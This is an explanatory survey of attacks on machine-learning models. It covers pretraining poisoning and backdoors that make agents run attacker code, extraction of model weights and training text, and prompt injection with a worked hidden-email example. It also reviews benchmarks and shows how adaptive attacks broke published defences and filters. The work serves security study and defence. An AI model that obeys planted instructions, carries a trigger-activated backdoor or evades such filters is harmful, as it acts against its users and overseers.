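The result is strong for the behaviour tested, producing gibberish, but that behaviour is easy to plant and does limited harm. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code and bypassing safety rules, which were harder to plant in earlier work. Souly and colleagues did plant a more harmful behaviour, compliance with dangerous requests, but only while fine-tuning existing models. The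 number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. But outsiders can rarely access fine-tuning data, and the study does not show that 250 web documents would make a model comply with dangerous requests.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant that refuses dangerous requests. In one of their smaller experiments, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German gradually weakened as the model trained on clean text.

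### What survives later training

A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used much more poisoned data to test whether planted behaviours survive clean post-training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker controlled 0.1%. Three of the four behaviours were still measurable after post-training: producing gibberish, repeating a confidential prompt, and favouring a particular product or false fact. The last needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the topic. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not survive. Gibberish persisted even when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the data.

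In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues reported that a much more dangerous behaviour can survive further training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent could issue a command to download and run a program the attacker chose. The table gives the share of test prompts on which this happened at least once in 32 attempts.

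| Parameters | Trigger: an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt, since the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would then be 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. But an agent in wide use would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The file path is the more worrying trigger because the victim's own request can contain it, so the attacker does not have to plant anything at the time of use. This trigger worked equally well with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. Clean post-training made almost no difference at the largest size, where the figure was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

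These results do not extend the 250-document finding to harmful behaviour. The main experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens in all, with the rare string as the trigger. The agent then issued the command within 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the numbers at this level are mostly noise. Still, they suggest that an amount of poison that reliably makes a model produce gibberish has only a marginal effect when the intended behaviour is more complicated.

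Studies also disagree on whether larger models keep more of a planted behavior after post-training. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found the reverse. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. The two studies planted different behaviors, and both used models far smaller than leading commercial ones.

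Data cleaning may also remove some poison before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting documents with a language model, now a common step, eliminated the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. The gibberish attack, which the best-known experiment used, is therefore easier to remove than plausible prose.

### Copying a model through its answers

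In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to learn about its weights. A linear classifier for images of 784 pixels has 784 weights and one constant. If it reports its exact score, an attacker can find the constant by submitting a completely black image, and each weight by submitting an image with only that pixel lit, so 785 queries recover the whole model. The weights of a deep network are harder to recover, so an attacker usually trains a new model on the target's answers instead, as in the attacks on Amazon's and Google's services described earlier.

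An attacker can calculate part of a large language model from its responses to queries. The model's last layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have tens of thousands of entries. However many lists of scores an attacker collects, at most h of them can be linearly independent, so counting the independent ones reveals h. The same calculation gives the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this method to recover the last layers of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in queries, and found that h was 1,024 and 2,048.

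OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces in response, and the method never reached the layers underneath. Imitation is harder to prevent, because an imitator needs the same answers that customers pay for. An attacker can use a copy to prepare adversarial examples. The attacker can also use it to reconstruct training data, as Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*.

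### Telling whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference can do harm without revealing the contents of a record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, then learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the loss on a record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. A more careful attacker trains several imitation models with known training sets to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members.

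In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) queried models to infer which records they had been trained on. They used Google's and Amazon's services to train classifiers on 10,000 shopping records. Their attack distinguished records in the training set from other records with a median accuracy of 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

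Results on language models are much weaker, and many of the reported successes came from flawed tests. To test an attack, researchers need some texts that were in the training data (members) and some that were not (non-members). It is convenient to use older articles as members and articles published after the model's training as non-members, but an attack can then score well by recognising the date from names and events in the text, without learning anything about the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that simple classifiers that did not use the model outperformed the published attacks on such tests. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) drew members and non-members from the same source and found that most attacks barely beat guessing.

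Membership in the training data is also hard to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a critique of research on attacking language models, that the training text has no clear boundaries between data points and that similar or identical passages recur throughout it. If the text lacks a news report but includes fifty websites that quote most of it, it is unclear whether the report counts as a member. A positive result from one of these tests is therefore poor evidence that a company used a particular document. A negative result does not show that the document is safe, because the attacks may be too weak to detect it.

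### Recovering training text

Training-data extraction goes further and gets the model to reproduce the text itself. The attacker generates a large amount of output and picks out passages to which the model gives a suspiciously high probability, especially if a different model gives them a low one. Wang and Luan observe that this selection is a form of membership inference. It can succeed where the usual tests fail, because the attacker needs only a few passages that the model has memorised very strongly and does not have to classify typical documents correctly.

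In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) tried to recover training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They selected 1,800 candidate passages from the model's output, and 604 were memorised training text. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses.

Training a model as a chatbot makes it less likely to recite such passages in normal use, but does not necessarily erase them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries that disrupted ChatGPT's usual conversational behaviour, and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so they had to confirm the passages by matching them against public web text. Without the training data, outsiders have more difficulty measuring leaks, and this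 check would miss any memorised text that is not public.

Accuracy tests would not have revealed any of these backdoors or leaks. Hu's poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean version scored 58.3%. The query attacks can succeed without the model giving a wrong answer, because a model that recites a stranger's phone number has correctly predicted its training text, as it was trained to do.

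## Why do language models follow instructions hidden in what they read?

A language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and any document it looks up as one continuous stretch of text. It has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in its design stops it from following the ones in the document. Anyone who can add text to what the model reads, for example by sending its user an email, can therefore try to give it instructions. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to the model's weights or training data.

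### One sequence of tokens

The text that reaches an assistant usually has three origins. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. The user types a request. The program that runs the model then fetches web pages, emails or files, often because the model asked for them. It joins everything into one list of tokens, t₁ to tₙ, and the model computes

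P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The program picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the model again. Actions work the same way: the model writes the name of a tool and the details to use, and the program carries out the call.

Nothing in the formula records who wrote each token. Developers put marker tokens around the different parts of the input and train models to give the system prompt and the user priority over fetched material. But the markers are only more tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency. An operating system checks a program's permissions before letting it delete a file, but a language model has no such check between reading a sentence and acting on it.

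### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen a similar problem before. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by taking the name a customer types and pasting it into a command. A malicious customer can type punctuation that ends the command early, followed by a command of their own, and the database will run both.

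Parameterised queries fix this. The website first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out what the command does. The website then sends the name, which the database treats only as a value to search for. If someone types a command into the box, the database looks for a customer whose name is that text and finds none.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns that comparing the two attacks can mislead. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no stage at which its task is fixed before it processes the data.

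A database also doesn't need to understand a customer's name, but an assistant is useful because what it reads affects what it does. If a user asks it to pay a bill saved as a file, it has to take the amount and the payee from the file. No rule of grammar separates a genuine line giving the account to pay from one an attacker has added. To tell them apart, the model has to judge what the user wanted, and it can get that wrong.

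### An email with a hidden request

Suppose Maya asks her AI assistant to summarise her unread email. One message is a gardening club's newsletter. Its sender has used white text on a white background to ask any AI assistant to praise tomatoes in its summary.

1. The program gives the model the system prompt, a description of the available tools and Maya's request.
2. The model writes a call to the mail tool. The program runs it and adds the text of the messages to the sequence. The colour of the letters is lost, so the hidden sentence now looks like all the others.
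3. The model begins the summary. The hidden sentence is worded as an instruction about summaries, which fits the task in hand, so it makes a remark about tomatoes more likely.
4. If the model's training to treat emails as mere material has the stronger effect, it leaves the request out or reports that the newsletter contains one. Otherwise Maya gets a summary that praises tomatoes, with no sign of why.

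An assistant that can only write summaries can at worst mislead Maya. If it can also send email, a hidden sentence could make it forward her private messages to a stranger. A payment tool would put her money at risk, and a shell would let the attacker run programs on her computer. David C advises developers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

Even an assistant with limited tools can do damage. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message contains instructions to mark a reminder about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user reads the summary and misses the deadline. Most interfaces keep a log of the assistant's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues note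 that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

### How jailbreaks differ

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who might wrap a forbidden request in a role-play. Prompt injections come from a third party, and the user may have done nothing unusual. Training models to refuse requests for dangerous content offers little protection against prompt injection because the hidden request may be an ordinary one, such as marking an email as read, that is harmful only when the wrong person makes it.

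A model's resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence about the other. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested only jailbreaks for the ranking it announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It found hundreds of reusable jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests in which the attacker talks to the model directly, adopts personas and rewords refused requests. Most of these attacks are jailbreaks as defined here, so we can infer little from Cisco's figures about how an assistant would handle Maya's newsletter.

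### How researchers measure resistance

A widely used test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for agents. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. They paired every user task with every injection task in the same workplace:

| Workplace | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
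|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

By June 2026 there were over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In each case, the test software plants the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After the agent works on the user's task, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

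AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Suppose that in 100 attacked cases an agent does only the user's task 70 times, both tasks 10 times, only the attacker's task 5 times and neither 15 times. Its utility under attack is 70% and its attack success rate is 15%. Both scores are needed because an agent that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless.

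A low attack success rate can also result from a model's limited ability. In 2024 the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. The attack's wording also mattered. An injection that correctly named both the user and the model succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases, while getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%.

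A model could do well on such tests by learning to ignore anything in a document that looks like an instruction, but real work often involves following some of these instructions. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, therefore includes helpful instructions from third parties, as *StepGuard* (2026) explains.

### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker can send more than one email, and the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attempts, as it did for the poisoned agents. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack on this 2025 Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance, those rates would be 38% and over 99%. One likely reason for the difference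 is that the model resists almost every attempt in some situations and fails quickly in others.

How often hidden instructions succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt was 78.6%. Extra safeguards only reduced that to 57.1%. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards.

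### Results for current models

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which compares several companies' models on a Gray Swan benchmark. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5.

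In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness to instructions hidden in outside content and 99.99% for robustness to direct attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). These scores can't be ranked against Anthropic's because they come from OpenAI's own evaluation.

Two outside tests from late 2026 cover newer models. Gray Swan launched its public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of its results. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. The table shows the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded within the allowed attempts.

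| Test and publisher | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, published by Anthropic, July 2026 | 15 | Claude Opus 5 2.0%; Claude Opus 4.8 5.5%; Muse Spark 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
| FrontierBreach, PromptArmor | k = 5 (by the usual convention, five attempts) | Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4%; Gemini 4 Argon 4.3%; GPT-6 Astra 7.6%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 10.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol 33.3%; Grok 4.5 91.4% |
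| Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan, December 2026 | 15 | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%; Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

Neither outside tester is entirely disinterested. PromptArmor sells security services, and Gray Swan (2026) does private evaluations for AI companies, although it funds its public tests itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. Both found Google's Gemini 4 models the most resistant to hidden instructions. The order of those two models means little, because PromptArmor's margins of error (2.2 points for Carbon and 2.9 for Argon) overlap.

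Human attackers also beat every model in a large public contest. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of Gray Swan, several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes, invited people to attack 13 models, mostly from 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

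NIST reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models in the contest were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Anyone running a less resistant model may therefore face attacks developed against the most resistant ones.

### Is the flaw structural?

At a London security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. He argued that models process everything as a single sequence of tokens and have no reliable way to enforce different privileges for the system prompt, the user and retrieved content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes him as a contributor to OWASP, a project that publishes widely used guidance on software security, but the argument is his own, not a formal OWASP position.

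David C largely agrees. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. In his view, training a model to give some text priority only adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't inherently separate them.

The lack of an enforced boundary doesn't settle how often a model will fail, though. A human secretary reads the boss's notes and strangers' letters with the same eyes, and rarely takes orders from the letters. A model might learn to be as reliable. (The analogy flatters the model somewhat, because an attacker can't rehearse a letter on thousands of copies of the secretary.)

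Recent results suggest that developers can substantially reduce the success rate of these attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the public contest, but its successors lead both of the outside tests. The rate doesn't automatically fall as models improve. OpenAI's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark barely changed between GPT-5.5 (20.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%). In research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, more training on attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

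The low rates also depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 failed in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark and in 10.0% on FrontierBreach, which appears to have allowed only five attempts. The two tests used different tasks and attacks, so neither figure is wrong, but a company that relied on the lower one could badly underestimate its risk. Attackers can also design new attacks for a particular system, as researchers have done to break many published defences.

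The most optimistic claim comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it used a web browser. That result required two layers of software outside the model, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%, and the smaller Sonnet 5 did better, at 0.93%. Training alone had therefore not stopped every attack. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

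Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Fogel and David C want a boundary that holds against every input, which no current model has. Developers mostly claim to have lowered the rate of successful attacks. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier 1% attack success rate for Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk.

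Whether a low success rate is tolerable depends on how many people an attacker can reach and what their assistants can do. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 people whose assistants each have an independent 0.2% chance of following the email's instructions. On average two assistants will follow them, and the chance that at least one does is 86%. This is harmless if the assistants only praise tomatoes, but if they can make payments, two people may lose their savings. David C advises that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

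## Why have so many defences failed?

Defenders have to finish a design before attackers start work on it, so attackers can study the design and look for whatever it misses. Many published defences failed because their inventors had tested them only against existing attacks. When other researchers designed attacks for those particular defences (adaptive attacks), most of the reported protection disappeared.

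### Adversarial training

The most durable defence for image classifiers is to train the network on attacked images, using the worst-case loss of Mądry and colleagues introduced earlier. The developer looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change δ that causes the highest loss on the image x. The outer minimum is the developer's problem: choose weights that keep even this loss low on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent:

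1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Attack each image with several gradient steps, using the network's present weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images for their original, correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
5. Take the next batch and attack it afresh.

The program has to keep making new attacks because each adjustment to the network can change which images fool it. If the program computed all the attacked images at the start, the network could learn to resist those images and little else.

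This makes training require much more computation. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes 11 passes through the network and back instead of one. Training with a single attack step requires much less computation, but the network can learn to resist the one-step attack while losing its resistance to longer ones, even as the training loss still looks good. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast method that avoids the problem in only half its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The only better result in the comparison came from a multi-step method that required several times as much computation.

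Adversarial training does not guarantee that a network will resist attacks. The attack in step 2 finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest, so a better attack may still succeed. A network can also resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. And the training covers only changes within the chosen budget.

Later attacks have only slightly reduced the measured robustness of adversarial training, which is evidence in its favour. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Three years later, RobustBench listed their method at 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks.

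### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can succeed. One widely used method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It can be added to any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
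2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the answers.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. From the counts, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.

If p is above one half, the answer stays the same under every change δ whose length is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The length ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

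The formula works because adding δ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, the winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p is 0.99. Then R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. A change of length 0.5 would leave the winning share at 91% or higher, and only a change of length 1.16 or more could overturn the vote.

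That budget is small if the attacker spreads the change over the whole image. In a colour image with 150,528 pixel values, changing every value by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps, uses it up. The common budget of 8/255 per value allows a change of length 12.2, about ten times as long. But the certificate also covers some changes that the 8/255 budget excludes, such as turning a single pixel value from fully dark to fully bright.

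The certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change, so it can protect a wrong answer. If the classifier mistakes most noisy copies of a cat for a dog, the proof protects the answer "dog". There is also a small chance, which the developer chooses in advance, that the estimate p was too high. The proof does not cover changes that exceed the length limit, and even a slight rotation usually does.

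More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the image harder to recognise. In the 2019 paper, a network gave the correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

### Defences that hide gradients

Some defences stop gradient attacks without making the model any harder to fool. They can do this by making the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel, useless to the attacker.

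The linear cat classifier described earlier has 150,528 inputs and weights of size 0.001, so changing every input by 8/255 could shift its score by 4.7. A developer might try to defend it by first rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17, which leaves 16 levels of brightness. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so every computed slope is zero. The fast gradient sign method multiplies ε by the sign of the slope, which is also zero, so it leaves the image unchanged. The developer would see the attack fail on every image and might report a robust accuracy as high as the ordinary accuracy.

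But the classifier is about as weak as before. If an attacker raises a pixel value by 8 steps, the value crosses into the next level in about 8 cases out of 17, and its rounded value then jumps by 17. The average rise is 8 steps, the same as without rounding, so the score still shifts by about 4.7. The attacker only needs to know which way to push each pixel, and can find out by computing the slopes as if the rounding step did not exist or by attacking a substitute model without the defence.

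Other defences hide gradients in different ways. If a defence randomly resizes each image, the gradients vary from one run to the next, but an attacker can average them over many runs. A very confident network can have a loss so small that the computer stores it as zero, which leaves no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing its answers.

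In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues presented at the same conference, was not among the seven.

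A tester can look for warning signs that an attack isn't working properly. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so if a black-box attack works better, the white-box attack has probably failed for a technical reason. Likewise, several small gradient steps should do at least as well as one large step. RobustBench's standard test includes both white-box and black-box attacks.

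### What re-testing found

By 2020, many researchers knew that they should test defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, even though the papers proposing them had attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that an adaptive attack needs careful tuning to the defence it faces, and that no automatic procedure can replace this work.

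Adaptive tests, which tailor attacks to each defence, are difficult to use in large comparisons. RobustBench calls them valuable but too slow to standardise, so it runs the same attacks on every model and excludes some types of defence that those attacks can't measure reliably. Even with these fixed attacks, its leaderboard in late 2020 included four published defences whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from between 89% and 94% to between 0.00% and 1.35% under attack. At least 15 defences newer than Mądry and colleagues' method ranked below it, though some of them used smaller networks.

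The leaderboard also shows real progress. The top entry in late 2020 had 65.87% robust accuracy, nearly 22 points more than Mądry and colleagues' method. By April 2026 the top entry had the 73.71% mentioned earlier, the best robust accuracy to date when measured by the strongest attack tried on each network.

Adversarial training has gained about 30 points since 2018, but the best network still fails on more than a quarter of the images, even though the test uses small photographs, only ten classes and an artificial limit on the attacker. Progress on the leaderboard also seems to have slowed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models in this category, all from 2018 to 2024. Researchers may have reached a limit, or many may have moved on to language models.

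### Twelve defences for language models

Testing did not improve when research moved to language models. Most researchers tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs with small computing budgets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

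The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, largely followed each defence's original test. Against each defence, they used whichever of four types of attack seemed most likely to work: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human attackers. They then checked the successes by hand. They allowed the attacks a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence at all, rather than how efficiently.

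The defences fall into four groups. Some add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Some train the model on examples of attacks. Some use a separate model as a filter to scan text for attacks. The rest rely on a hidden check, such as a secret word that the model must repeat to show that the text has not diverted it from its task. The table shows how often the adaptive attacks reached the attacker's goal.

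| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (as low as 1% with a fixed list of attacks) |
| Added wording | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% (2% with a fixed list) |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
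| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76% without knowledge of the defence, 95% with it |

The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the 100% figure does not measure how well a typical attacker performs.

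Nasr and colleagues attribute much of the failure to training on a fixed collection of attacks. A model can learn to resist those attacks without learning to resist new ones. The same can happen to an image classifier if its training program never updates the attacks. Filters are also vulnerable because they are themselves neural networks, which attackers can fool. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

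The percentages in the table are not comparable across defences, because the tests differed. Some conditions also favoured the attacker. The programs that attacked filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which outsiders often lack. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters still stop some unsophisticated attacks, but argue that a defence is not secure if anyone can break it by renting computers for a day.

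In some tests, combining several filters did not solve the problem. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) gives a small example of how a combination can look stronger than it is. Munirathinam, an independent developer, tested a detector that caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none after an adaptive attacker rewrote them. In another test, a set of detectors caught all 20 texts that had evaded one of its members. But the attacker had written those texts to beat that one detector, so the result is little evidence of how the set would perform against an attack designed to beat all of it.

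### Is this research making progress?

Rando and colleagues think the situation is worse for language models than it was for image classifiers. In their position paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 produces a wrong label. For a jailbreak, somebody has to decide whether the output is harmful, and most people can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Some apparent successes are trivial, because a user who gets a model to repeat dangerous text they supplied has learned nothing. Jailbreaks also have no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because a dangerous answer is dangerous however strange the request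 was, whereas an altered picture of a cat must still look like a cat for the attack to be interesting.

The problem is harder to solve for language models partly because text is made of separate tokens. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different, so gradients are a much poorer guide. People still find the best attacks on language models by hand, so developers lack the fast, strong, automatic attack that adversarial training needs in every round. There is also no clear limit on the attacker, so a certificate like R has no defined set of changes to cover.

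Evaluation is harder because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both models miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers can't always repeat a test.

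The paper applies this argument to six research areas, including unlearning. Unlearning once meant removing the influence of a particular training example from a trained model, and exact methods exist for that. Researchers now also want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge of biological weapons, without damaging the model's knowledge of biology. Nobody has precisely defined success at this, and an attacker may be able to retrain the model as well as question it.

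The complaint about definitions is weaker for prompt injection, where Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goal is often clear. AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, uses ordinary code to check whether an agent sent the money. Their objections about unlimited attacks and weak automatic search still apply.

The paper also discusses four opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have stopped working on artificial puzzles and started studying real attackers. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real danger can be useful even when the problem is poorly defined. But they doubt a field that can't solve carefully limited problems will solve open-ended ones.

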